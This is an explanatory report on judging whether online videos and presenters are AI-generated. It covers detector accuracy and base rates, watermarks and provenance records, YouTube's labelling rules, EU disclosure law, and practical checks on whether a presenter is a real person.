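Chatbots sometimes mistake AI-generated video for real footage, or the reverse. In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims it was checking, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok identified an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its article. Full Fact did not report how many answers were correct, so an error rate can't be calculated. OpenAI objected that the test used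 links to posts instead of the video files and did not reflect the normal ChatGPT product. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that it got correct answers when it later tried the same questions on its website.

### How often a positive verdict is right

As with text detectors, a positive verdict means less when AI is rare. Suppose a video detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These rates are assumed, and are far better than those in the tests above. In a feed of 1,000 videos, 210 of them AI-made, it flags 189 AI videos and about 40 genuine ones, so a positive verdict is right about 83% of the time. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-made, it flags 18 of them and 49 genuine videos, and is right about 27% of the time. In general,

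share of positive verdicts that are right = (AI share × hit rate) / (AI share × hit rate + genuine share × false alarm rate)

The 21% is Kapwing's figure for AI slop among Shorts, and the 2% is close to what Jones and colleagues found among standard-length science videos in early 2025. The table shows the formula's results for the assumed detector and for some measured rates, including those of the untrained viewers in Sarfraz and colleagues' experiment.

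| Who or what gives the verdict | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Right if 21% are AI | Right if 2% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 90% | 5% | 83% | 27% |
| WaveRep on reposted clips | 14% | 1% | 79% | 22% |
| Decoder pattern, median generator | 34% | 5% | 64% | 12% |
| RA-Bench reviewers | 60% | 23% | 41% | 5% |
| Untrained viewers | 57% | 36% | 30% | 3% |
| Traditional detectors, closed generators in RA-Bench | 4% | 5% | 19% | 2% |

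The rates come from different collections, so the table doesn't rank the detectors. It shows that false alarms matter more than misses when deciding whether to believe a positive verdict. WaveRep catches only one AI clip in seven, yet its positive verdicts are right almost as often as those of the assumed detector. Its negative verdicts are nearly useless, because about 19% of the clips it doesn't flag would still be AI, compared with 21% of all clips before the check.

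### What a score from a detection website means

A score of "92% AI" does not mean that there is a 92% chance that the video is AI-made. A video with that score is less likely to be AI-made if it comes from a feed where AI is rare, and the score doesn't account for the feed. Many detectors also routinely give extreme scores. Sun, Li and colleagues found that most real videos scored below 0.1%, so a score that low is ordinary and doesn't indicate special certainty.

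A high score is a reason to look more closely at the video, but it isn't enough to accuse the maker, and it doesn't measure whether the claims are true. The viewer also needs to know whether the website examined the pictures, the voice or both. If the website accepts short clips, it is better to submit one suspicious shot from the sharpest copy available than a whole montage. Agreement between two websites is weaker evidence than it seems, because their programs may have learned the same shortcuts.

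The tests in this section used research detectors and general-purpose models, not commercial detection websites or YouTube's own detector, so a particular website may do better or worse. Viewers can roughly estimate how often a website flags genuine videos by submitting ten that they know to be genuine and that resemble the suspicious one in subject, length and picture quality. If the website flags three of them, its result for the suspicious video deserves little weight. If it flags none, that is encouraging, but ten videos are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 25%.

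## What do labels, watermarks and provenance records tell a viewer?

A watermark is a signal that a generator's developer deliberately hides in the sound or pictures, unlike the accidental traces that detection software looks for. A provenance record is signed data attached to the file. Either one can show, with near certainty, that a particular company's tool handled a clip. A clip with neither may still be AI-generated, because many generators add no readable mark and ordinary editing can destroy the marks that others add. The label that a platform shows with a video often means only that the uploader answered yes to a question about AI.

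### How a watermark works

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the watermark that viewers can most easily check. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for pictures. After a generator finishes an image, a separate neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to see. A matching network, the decoder, can then estimate whether a copy contains the pattern, without needing the original image or the prompt. The pattern can also carry a short code with more information about the image's origin. In audio, the watermark is in the frequencies of the sound, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

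The watermark encoder works on finished images, so other companies can add it to their own generators, and someone who runs an open-source model at home can leave it out.

A stronger pattern would survive more editing but might become visible, so the developers must compromise. In DeepMind's own tests on images, the version it offers to partners caught 99.72% of watermarked images even after the most damaging edits tested, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, Rijo reports. The detectors that Liu and colleagues tested on reposted video caught at most 15% of AI-made clips at a false alarm rate of 1%. The two tests used different material, but the gap is large mainly because the decoder looks for one known signal, while a detector relies on traces that an unfamiliar generator might have left.

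A positive result means that an AI tool processed at least part of the file, but the scene may still be real. OpenAI, which adds SynthID to its images and audio, warns that the mark doesn't show how much its tools changed or whether the content is accurate. A photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post could get the same result as someone who generated the whole street. Someone could also try to discredit genuine footage by running it through an AI editor to add a watermark, though Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* notes that very small edits may not leave a detectable one.

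A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because Google's public detector covers SynthID marks from only four companies: Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. It doesn't cover Grok Imagine, which accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the estimated text-to-video output in 2026. It also doesn't cover Kling and Seedance 2.0, whose clips most often passed as real in RA-Bench.

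Suppose Google's public detector finds a watermark in a quarter of AI-made videos and wrongly reports a watermark in 0.1% of genuine ones. In a feed where 21% of videos are AI-made, a positive result would be right more than 98% of the time. A video with a negative result would still have a 17% chance of being AI-made, down only slightly from 21% before the check. The quarter is a guess, and Google has not given an error rate for the detector, but with any plausible figures a positive result would be much more informative than a negative one.

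Google's help page wrongly says that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image or video. The same page later says that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations, so a missing mark does not prove that Google's AI wasn't used.

### How a provenance record works

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies usually call the records Content Credentials. When a camera or program that supports the standard saves a file, it records what it did, for example that a certain AI tool generated the picture. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would come out differently if anyone altered the file, and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Other software can use the signature to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.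 An editing program that supports the standard adds its own entry and signs again, so the file builds up a history.

The signature shows who vouches for the record, but not whether the events in the video happened as described. If a camera that signs its recordings filmed "William", the actor with the invented identity, the record would correctly show that a camera filmed him.

Provenance records are easy to lose. OpenAI explains that taking a screenshot, converting the file or uploading it to a platform can remove them. A photo montage is especially likely to lose them because its maker combines files from many sources and exports a new one. If the editing program doesn't support the provenance standard, the new file has no record, even if every source file had one. A watermark contains less information than a record but is harder to remove, so OpenAI uses both on its images.

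Viewers on YouTube don't have the uploaded file, so they depend on YouTube to read the file's provenance record. If a valid record of version 2.1 or higher marks the entire video as made with AI, YouTube shows this under "How this content was made" in the expanded description, or on the player. A line beginning "Info from" names whoever signed the record. YouTube may also use a record to show that a video was "Captured with a camera". This label is one of the few signals that count in favour of a video being genuine, but its absence means little.

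A provenance record can trigger an error message even if nobody forged it. Google lists several possible causes, including a bug in the program that wrote the record, an editing program that changed the file without updating the history, and a record from a product not on the C2PA's approved list. Gemini accepts only records that use version 2.2 or later, so it may reject a record that YouTube accepts.

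### Checking tools in late 2026

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in early October 2026, after more than a year of access for selected testers. A user signs in and uploads a picture, video or sound file, and the site reports whether it detected a watermark. For video and audio, it also marks the segments that contain one. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says support for Apple's tools is coming soon.

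The detector probably misses some AI-generated narration. InfoQ (2026) reported in May that ElevenLabs, the voice-cloning service used in several of the listening experiments, was adopting SynthID. But in October the detector's front page listed four companies, and ElevenLabs was not one of them. A negative result for a narrator's voice therefore doesn't rule out that it was made with ElevenLabs.

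Other companies have their own tools. The table combines their help pages with a summer 2026 survey of checking tools by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026).

| Tool | Accepts | Looks for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Pictures, video, audio | SynthID from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Requires signing in; daily limits |
| Gemini app | Pictures, video under 90 seconds, audio under an hour | SynthID from Google only; provenance records | About ten video checks a day, five minutes in total |
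| OpenAI's verification page | Pictures, audio, PDFs | SynthID and provenance records from OpenAI | No video |
| Meta's scanner | Pictures, video, audio, or a public web address | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Video up to 50 MB; missed some cropped pictures |
| TikTok's detector | Pictures, video | Marks from ByteDance tools such as CapCut and Dreamina | Preview version; video up to 100 MB |

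Detection tools can give false reassurance even about images made with the same company's AI. The EBU reports that in a Reuters test in July, Meta's scanner missed some cropped images that Meta's own AI had generated. EBU staff found that Google's SynthID detector missed a Google-generated image when they photographed it on a screen.

To check a YouTube video, a viewer will usually have to make a screen recording of the suspicious passage, with sound, at the highest quality YouTube offers. Recording compresses the video again, which makes a negative result even less conclusive. If the tool finds a watermark, the viewer then needs to check where it is. In a sample answer from Google, Gemini finds SynthID in ten seconds of the audio and none in the pictures. That would be good evidence of a synthetic voice or sound effect in those seconds, but it wouldn't show whether the pictures were real.

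Viewers cannot yet use watermarks to find out whether AI wrote a script. OpenAI now watermarks text that ChatGPT generates in the EU by slightly changing how likely the model is to choose particular words. The pattern could in principle survive when a narrator reads the text aloud, since the words stay the same. But OpenAI lets only approved institutions, such as research groups, use the text detector. In OpenAI's tests at a false alarm rate of 1%, the standard version caught between 42% of watermarked texts (in Romanian) and 69% (in Spanish).

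### YouTube's labels

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024. At first, the label for most videos was in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. Videos about sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance also had a label on the video itself, according to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*.

YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* sets out two changes. The label for photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered now appears between the player and the description, or over the picture in a Short. The label for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content stays in the expanded description. Since May 2026, YouTube has also been adding labels automatically when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use and the creator hasn't said whether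 they used AI.

Creators who think an automatic YouTube label is wrong can usually change it themselves. They cannot change it if they made the content with YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo or Dream Screen, or if a provenance record shows that the content is entirely AI-generated. YouTube's current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, adds that labels applied after a manual review are permanent too. It also describes the rule on provenance records more broadly, as covering any content with C2PA metadata.

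Under YouTube's rules, a label alone does not affect how YouTube recommends a video or whether the video can earn money. Creators who repeatedly fail to disclose risk having videos removed or losing their share of advertising revenue. A creator can still falsely answer no to the disclosure question, and YouTube's announcement describes automatic labels only for videos whose creators left the question unanswered. The announcement also does not include figures for how often YouTube's detector catches AI-generated videos or wrongly flags others.

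### Does a synthetic voiceover need a label?

YouTube requires disclosure when AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, generates a realistic scene that never occurred, or creates music that is the main focus of the video. A stock synthetic voice reading over real photographs fits none of these cases, so such a video probably needs no label. However, YouTube's examples of what does and doesn't need disclosure don't mention stock voices, and YouTube says the examples are incomplete.

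YouTube's rules for cloned voices are clearer. Creators can clone their own voice for narration without disclosing it. In April 2026, YouTube's page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* still listed cloning someone else's voice as something to disclose. YouTube has since removed that example, but its rule about making real people appear to say things should still cover most such clones.

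| What the maker did | Label required on YouTube? |
|---|---|
| Used a stock synthetic voice over real or stock pictures | Probably not; the rules don't mention it |
| Narrated with a clone of their own voice | No |
| Made a clone of another person's voice say something that person didn't say | Yes |
| Had a language model write the script | No |
| Generated realistic footage of an event that never happened | Yes |
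| Generated a photorealistic presenter who doesn't exist | Almost certainly, though no example covers exactly this |
| Hired an actor to read an AI-written script | No |
| Put a real photograph of one event over a story about another | No, because this involves no AI |

On this reading, the Wells Fargo video from New York Reports needed no AI label, even if AI generated the whole script and narration, because its pictures were real clips of other things. A viewer who takes a missing label to mean that a person made the video will be wrong about many photo montages, even when their makers followed the disclosure rules.

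### How often labels appear, and what viewers do with them

Makers also break the rules. For example, the generated newsreaders in the network of 26 channels that DFRLab described had no labels. The best count from other platforms comes from an audit that Stanusch and colleagues carried out in June 2025. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results were labelled, compared with three of 13 (23%) on Instagram. Thirteen posts are too few to show that Instagram did worse. The researchers could count only the AI imagery they recognised, so the true shares are lower if the most convincing fakes are labelled less often.

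Some of these labels were hard to see. TikTok displayed its own label consistently in the app and on the web, but it also let creators disclose with a hashtag, which they could put at the end of a long description. Instagram's label often took an extra tap to see in the app and didn't appear in a web browser.

A visible label does not necessarily put viewers off. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) describes more than 300 accounts and channels that the research company Graphika found on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and elsewhere. Over 150 of them used a recurring set of invented AI presenters to comment on world affairs, the economy, gold and silver. More than 140 YouTube channels used deepfakes of real people, including the television host Rachel Maddow. Most of the YouTube videos had a label saying that AI had generated, altered or dubbed them, but viewers still subscribed, and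 some left comments and questions. Graphika saw no such labels on the other platforms.

Perhaps these viewers never noticed the labels. Graphika identified the accounts with invented presenters in May and June 2026, as YouTube was moving its labels out of the expanded description, so many people may have watched before the change. This explanation is weaker for news and finance videos, which were already supposed to have a more prominent label, but people who listen while doing something else could miss that label too.

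Others may have seen the label and misunderstood it. A notice that a video contains altered or synthetic content doesn't specify whether that means the background, the voice or the person talking, so a viewer could easily assume it means the illustrations. The word "dubbed" is even more misleading, because it suggests that a machine has translated a real speaker's words.

Viewers may also have understood it and not minded. Someone who wants to know why the price of silver fell may care more about the explanation than about who delivers it, and Sadek and Turner found much of the commentary factual and unbiased. At least some people noticed that one presenter kept reappearing, because social media users made a meme of the presenter's appearances on 154 channels. A question in the comments doesn't prove that the viewer thought the presenter was human, since a person who runs the channel could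 answer it.

Graphika's findings don't show which explanation is the most common. To find out, researchers would have to ask viewers whether they saw the label and what they thought it meant. Even viewers who understood it might trust the channel as much as before. The subscriptions also don't show how many viewers the labels drove away, because there is no comparison group of similar unlabelled videos. By the time Graphika published its findings in July, more than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone, some removed for breaking YouTube's rules even though they had labelled their videos.

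### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act puts separate duties on the companies that supply AI systems and on the people who publish with them. The article has applied since 2 August 2026.

EU law requires suppliers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-made. This includes companies outside the EU if people use the output there. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, gave suppliers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August. A voluntary code of practice asks for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). OpenAI's approach fits this, since it combines watermarks with signed records.

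Publishers must clearly label deepfakes by the time a person first encounters them. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a publisher can't rely on the supplier's hidden watermark. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that purely personal use is exempt, but someone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. That should include many people who run YouTube channels for advertising revenue.

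EU law defines "deepfake" more broadly than everyday usage does. The term covers AI-made or altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so an invented newsreader may qualify. It is less clear whether a stock AI voice over genuine photographs qualifies. A realistic voice resembles a person who could exist, but the Commission's published answers give no such example, and much may depend on whether the audience expects a human narrator.

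Publishers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt only if a person or organisation holds legal responsibility for publishing the text and either a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance or an editor has had control over it. Checking the spelling does not count as review. The published answers don't cover whether a script counts as "text" once a narrator has read it aloud.

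The EU's labelling rules, which have applied since August, don't cover all AI-generated or modified content, although the EBU survey states that they do. Standard editing is exempt from the marking duty, and openly satirical or fictional works need only a label that doesn't spoil them. Publishers don't have to go back and label anything generated before 2 August 2026, so a European viewer browsing a channel's older uploads may find unlabelled deepfakes that comply with Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement.

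## How do viewers check that a presenter is a real person?

A label can show that AI generated a presenter, but most genuine videos carry nothing to show that the presenter is real. Viewers therefore have to check other sources, such as the presenter's old uploads, other people's recordings of the presenter or an employer's website. Someone making a fake can fill a new video with convincing details but has much less control over what other people have published or over the dates YouTube put on videos years ago.

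Researchers do not seem to have measured how often any of these checks gives the right answer. The table lists them from hardest to easiest to fake, based on a judgement of how much work faking each one would take.

| Check | What it rules out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads from 2022 or earlier with the same face and voice | A presenter invented with recent tools | Someone buys the channel and clones its former presenter |
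| Appearances on other people's channels or at public events | A figure who exists only in the channel's own videos | The "other" channels have the same owner |
| An employer's page that links to the channel | An invented expert, or a copy of a real one | The employer's website is fake too |
| Live streams with unplanned replies | A video finished in advance | Live avatars, face swaps, recordings played as live |
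| Long takes on location | A basic avatar at a desk | A generated face on real footage |
| Bloopers, gestures, a hand passed before the face | Only the crudest avatars | The maker adds them |

A real person can fail all six checks. For example, someone who started a channel last month, works alone and dislikes live streaming has no old uploads, employer's page or guest appearances. Failing the checks is therefore much weaker evidence that a presenter is AI-generated than passing them is that the presenter is real.

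### Old uploads and bought channels

Mike Caulfield, who co-wrote a book on checking online claims, recommends looking at an account's past. In Michigan Public's *AI video slop is everywhere*, he says that faking a video may be easy, but nobody can go back and create "ten years of history talking about Chicago hot dogs". A cautious viewer would look for videos posted before the end of 2022 because, according to GIJN, even AI-generated still portraits regularly had visible faults in January 2023.

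However, a faker can buy a channel with ten years of history. For *Chameleon Channels* (2025), Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin monitored Fameswap, an online market for social media accounts, from October 2024 to March 2025 and found 4,641 YouTube channels advertised for sale. One had 1.19 million subscribers and posted entertaining facts, mostly made with AI tools. It later became a political news channel with no trace of its former identity. Channels that changed identity generally kept gaining subscribers, so a large audience doesn't show that the presenter is the one people originally subscribed to.

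Cuevas and colleagues compared two snapshots of about 1.4 million channels, taken roughly three months apart, and estimate that 0.25% of channels, or one in 400, took on a new identity in that time. They counted a channel only if its new name had no visible connection to the old one and its description no longer referred to its past. The count therefore misses channels whose buyers kept the old name, and includes channels whose original owners started afresh. An unfamiliar news channel is probably more likely than the average channel to have been repurposed, because the repurposed channels posted more political and financial content than the others.

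Hackers can also take over old accounts. During the war with Iran in early 2026, Nikita Bier of X said the company had found one person running 31 accounts that posted AI-generated war videos, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. All 31 had been hacked, and were renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February.

Checking whether the same person appears in a channel's old videos is therefore more useful than checking when the channel was created. A viewer can sort the uploads by "Oldest", open one from 2022 or earlier, and compare the face and voice with those in a recent video. If the old videos are gone, the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages, may still have an earlier version of the channel's page. It is better to search there for the address that contains the channel's permanent ID, which begins with "UC", because the ID stays the same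 when the owner changes the channel's name.

Older videos of the same presenter show that the person existed and appeared on the channel, but the presenter in the latest upload could still be fake, because someone who bought the channel could use those videos to clone them.

### Other people's recordings and professional records

A guest appearance is good evidence that a presenter is real if the host is independent, because somebode else recorded and published it. An interview with an established broadcaster adds a lot, but one on a second unknown channel adds almost nothing, since one operator can run dozens of channels. Conferences and public debates are better still if both the organiser and audience members posted footage.

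A viewer can check a presenter's professional record on the employer's website. Anyone can write "former BBC correspondent" in a channel description, but it is much harder to get the employer to publish a page that names the presenter and links to the channel. If the page names the person but not the channel, the presenter may be a copy of a real employee, like the impersonated doctors that Science Feedback found. Searching for the employer's website is safer than following a link in the video description, which could lead to a fake site.

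According to Stout's *Made on YouTube 2026*, YouTube clarified in July 2026 that AI personas posing as human experts on health, legal, financial or political subjects, such as AI "doctors" and AI "lawyers", cannot earn money from YouTube. The rule covers only payment, so a channel that breaks it may stay online, especially if it sells something of its own.

Neither check exposes a hired presenter, since an actor like the one Tani identified can attend an event in person under an invented name.

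### Live streams, long takes and gestures

A live stream is useful evidence that a presenter is real if the presenter does something specific and unexpected, such as reading out a viewer's odd comment or picking up an object that a viewer has named. A video made in advance cannot show the presenter responding to a request that someone has just made. General remarks like "great question, thank you" prove nothing, because they fit any question.

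Live video doesn't prove that a presenter is real either. Face-swapping software can replace an operator's face as they speak, and a company can connect an avatar to a language model that answers viewers' chat messages. An operator can also broadcast an old recording as if it were live. Cuevas and colleagues cite research on scammers who used respectable-looking YouTube channels for brief live streams that sent viewers to fraudulent websites. One of these channels, "Ripple XRP", had 114,000 subscribers. There seem to be no figures on how often viewers recognise a live avatar.

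Long, unbroken takes have become weaker evidence that a presenter is real over the past year. In November 2025, Hany Farid still called short length the best clue that a video was AI-made, but generated clips have become much longer since. A five-minute walk through a market, with hands, shop signs and passers-by, would still be difficult to generate without visible errors. But such a take doesn't rule out a face swap, in which the maker puts a generated face on a real person in real footage.

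Having a presenter pass a hand in front of their face can expose a fake only if it was made by pasting a face onto footage and the maker left the resulting glitches in. Bloopers and hesitations are even easier to fake.

### The presenter who copied every "um"

In July 2025 a false rumour spread on TikTok that workers were installing incinerators at "Alligator Alcatraz", an immigration detention facility in the Florida Everglades. One video about it drew nearly 20 million views. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* investigated another, with more than 200,000 views, in which a realistic-looking person described the rumour to the camera. The presenter's words exactly matched those in a video that a different account had posted days earlier, including the stumbles, "ums" and "uhs".

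NPR asked two specialists to examine the video. Farid ran a forensic tool on it and others from the same account and concluded that they were AI-generated. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, reached the same conclusion after reviewing the videos. The evidence is good, but nobody behind the accounts has confirmed it. The accounts did not respond to NPR, which could not identify their owners.

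The same account had also used an AI-generated person to repeat the exact words of Ali Palmer, a creator in Dallas, from a video about a father jumping off a Disney cruise ship to save his child. Palmer was used to spam accounts reposting whole videos, but had not seen this before. Reporting copies to TikTok had achieved nothing. Copying someone's words with AI did not appear to break TikTok's rules, although they required a label on realistic AI-generated content. Labels appeared on the videos only after NPR published its story.

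NPR found two accounts that worked this way. Each had about 10,000 followers and followed nobody. Together they had drawn millions of views with stories about facelifts, a woman in a dog collar and the Duchess of Sussex.

Someone could make such a copy in at least two ways. One is to transcribe the original, hesitations included, and give the text to a speech program. Another is voice conversion, which changes the voice in a recording but keeps its timing, including every pause and "um". NPR did not establish which method the accounts used. Either way, the natural hesitation came from a different person, so it does not prove that the presenter is a live speaker.

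The copies were easier to expose by comparing videos. The clearest sign for Linvill was that the presenter's voice changed between videos, taking on a British accent in the one about the Duchess. Alex Hendricks, a shop worker in Montana, noticed the incinerator copy because TikTok happened to show it next to another video with the same monologue in a different voice. Viewers who don't come across such a pair can search for an unusual sentence from the transcript in quotation marks. This works best if the original speaker's words exist somewhere as text, because search engines index only some of the speech in videos.

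Hendricks posted a video to warn others, and hardly anyone watched it.

### Asking other viewers

Viewers can get help most easily by reading the comments or asking there. Kolina Koltai, an investigator at the research group Bellingcat, says in Michigan Public's report that comments often show that many people think a video is AI-generated, and that some accounts disclose their use of AI in their profile. A comment that links to the original footage can settle the question. But nobody seems to have measured how often commenters are right about a presenter, and a channel's owner can delete awkward questions or answer them in the presenter's name.

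Other viewers post the video to a Reddit forum such as r/isthisAI or r/RealOrAI. The best evidence on how well this works is Elmas (2026), *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, a study of r/RealOrAI. Some members post pictures or videos whose origin they know and challenge others to guess it. After 12 hours, a program summarises the comments and reveals the answer, which the poster gave it privately. Elmas compared the crowd's verdict with the poster's answer for 285 posts.

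| | AI-made posts called AI | Real posts called AI | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 285 posts | 80% | 33% | 72% |
| The 44 posts marked as video | 86% | 35% | 75% |

The crowd correctly identified most of the AI-made posts but also labeled a third of the real ones as AI. In a feed where 21% of videos were AI-made, a crowd with these rates would be right only about 39% of the time when it answered "AI". On the forum, where a larger share of posts are AI-made, 63% of the "AI" verdicts were correct. Members probably choose posts that are hard to judge, so the crowd might do better on ordinary videos.

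Forum members also became more suspicious over roughly a year. The odds that they would mistake a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. Their ability to catch AI-made posts improved at a similar rate, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

The reasons people give are more useful than the vote. Among 10,745 comments that explained a verdict, 70.5% pointed to something visible or audible, such as a strange hand or an odd voice, while only 3.9% had traced the picture or video to its source. Of the program's summaries of whole discussions, 20.6% mentioned a source. Elmas interprets this as a sign that discussion filters out poor evidence. The higher share could also be due to each discussion containing several comments. If 3.9% of comments mention a source, a group of six has about a 21% chance of including at least one that does.

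Of the 27 discussions with at least four reasoned comments, 85% reached the right verdict, compared with 45% of the 20 discussions with exactly three. These groups are too small to show that a fourth comment makes the difference. The test also provides little evidence about presenters in particular, because most of the posts were still pictures and only one of the challenge posts carried the forum's "Deepfake" tag.

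YouTube may also come to rely on viewers' impressions. In June 2026 Constantin reported that YouTube was testing viewer surveys to identify AI slop. If the viewers surveyed call genuine videos AI-generated as often as users of the Reddit forum do, YouTube will need other evidence before it acts on their answers.

### Asking Grok

On X, people reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and Grok, the platform's chatbot, usually answers within seconds. For *Fact-check? True!*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a 10% sample of such requests from January and February 2026, 47,899 in total. Of the requests that Grok answered, about 90% were about whether a claim was true and only 5% were about whether a picture or video was authentic. The sample understates people's interest in authenticity because it contains only messages with phrases like "is this true" or "fact-check this", which leaves out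 questions like "@grok is this AI?"

Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link that a viewer could check. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence. Wack and Warren also describe an earlier study by Renault and colleagues, in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). These figures are for claims in general. Grok did much worse at recognising AI-generated video in the test by Chomnalez and Marchl.

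Grok can be wrong about both AI-generated and genuine material. In June 2025 an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got more than 6.8 million views on X, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). When users asked whether it was real, Grok gave contradictory answers within minutes, Euronews (2025) reported. In March 2026 it labelled a genuine photograph of a fire in Glasgow as AI-made and said that a video of the same fire showed Tel Aviv, according to Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026). Repeating the question is a quick test, since contradictory answers cannot both be right, but a consistent answer may still be wrong. In Full Fact's longer trial, chatbots sometimes gave corrected answers days later, often citing fact-checkers whose work viewers could already have read.

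Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts, seldom helps viewers check that a presenter is real. Wack and Warren checked 29,294 posts for notes and found that only 3.3% displayed one. X's rules also don't allow it to display a note that merely confirms a post is accurate, so viewers can't tell from a missing note whether the person on screen is real.

### When the face belongs to a real person

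Viewers can confirm that a presenter exists and still be watching a fake video, because somebody can copy a real person's face. A doctor may have a genuine hospital page, twenty years of publications and recorded conference talks, yet never have recommended the pills advertised in the video.

When a video may be an AI copy of a real person, viewers can compare it with the person's official channel, which the person's own website or employer should link to. Searching YouTube for the name is less safe because impostors use it too. If the same video is on the official channel, it probably isn't an impostor's, though someone may have altered the version the viewer first saw. If it isn't there, the person may have recorded it for another channel, such as a podcast, so viewers can check whether that channel's host or the person's own social media accounts mention the appearance. If the person says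 the video is fake, that is strong evidence, but many people won't know that a copy of them exists.

YouTube's likeness detection is meant to tell people when AI-generated videos use their face. To enrol, an adult who owns or manages a channel submits a government-issued ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube may take up to five days to verify them. YouTube's software turns their face into a numerical template and compares each new upload with it once. The person sees a list of possible matches and can request a video's removal, make a copyright claim if it reuses their own footage, or leave it online. The list can include genuine footage, such as clips from their own videos posted on other channels.

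YouTube doesn't remove every copy that a person reports. It considers whether a video is parody or satire, for example, and in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* it promises to protect such material even when it criticises world leaders.

YouTube opened the system to members of its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, to a pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists in March 2026, and to talent agencies and the entertainers they represent in April, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). In May it extended the system to all adult creators. A spokesperson said this meant anybody could use it, according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*, so a doctor who has never posted a video could open a channel just to enrol. YouTube still describes the system as experimental, and it is not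 available in every country.

Since August an enrolled person's claim can block a video completely, without giving the uploader a strike, the formal penalty that can lead to the loss of a channel. The uploader can dispute the claim on four grounds:

- the person explicitly consented
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- AI did not make or alter the content
- the claimed content does not appear in the video.

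An AI label is not a defence, because it doesn't give the uploader permission to use someone's face.

In September YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices to likeness detection later in 2026, along with enrolment by phone. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer that makes matches more accurate. Likeness detection may therefore still miss a cloned voice over a photo montage with no face to match. On 4 December YouTube began to introduce a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

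Viewers can't use any of this to check a presenter themselves, because they can't see who has enrolled or whether a video has matched someone's face. A fake may stay online because the person it copies never enrolled, hasn't looked at the list, or chose to leave it up. The system also doesn't scan videos uploaded before the person enrolled, and it can't help with an invented presenter, since there is no real person to complain. Viewers who spot a copy can tell the real person, who can report it through YouTube's privacy complaint process even if the software missed it.

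### A five-minute check

GIJN divides its checks for journalists into 30-second, five-minute and longer ones, and advises them to estimate a probability instead of seeking certainty. A time limit suits ordinary viewers too. Suppose that "Daniel Marsh" sits at a desk on a channel called Global Desk Daily (both names are invented) and explains why oil prices are rising.

1. In the first minute, the viewer opens the description and the channel's profile. There is no AI label, employer or link to a personal website. The channel dates from 2015.
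2. In the second minute, the viewer sorts the uploads by "Oldest". The first is from February 2026, so the channel's age counts for nothing. Marsh has the same face and voice in three videos from different months. That rules out the carelessness of the TikTok accounts, but one saved avatar with one saved voice would look just as consistent.
3. In the third minute, the viewer searches for the name together with "journalist", and then with the channel's name. Only the channel's own pages mention this Daniel Marsh.
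4. In the fourth minute, the viewer submits a clear screenshot of the face to a reverse image search. A match might reveal a stock avatar or a real person with another name, but there is none, which settles nothing.
5. In the last minute, the viewer searches for an unusual sentence from the transcript and skims the comments for links. The sentence appears nowhere else. Two commenters call Marsh AI because of "dead eyes", and neither offers a source.

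The check ends here with the answer "unknown", because a real beginner and a well-made avatar would both have produced these results. An old channel with only new videos may have a new owner, but many people use an account to watch YouTube for years before they post anything.

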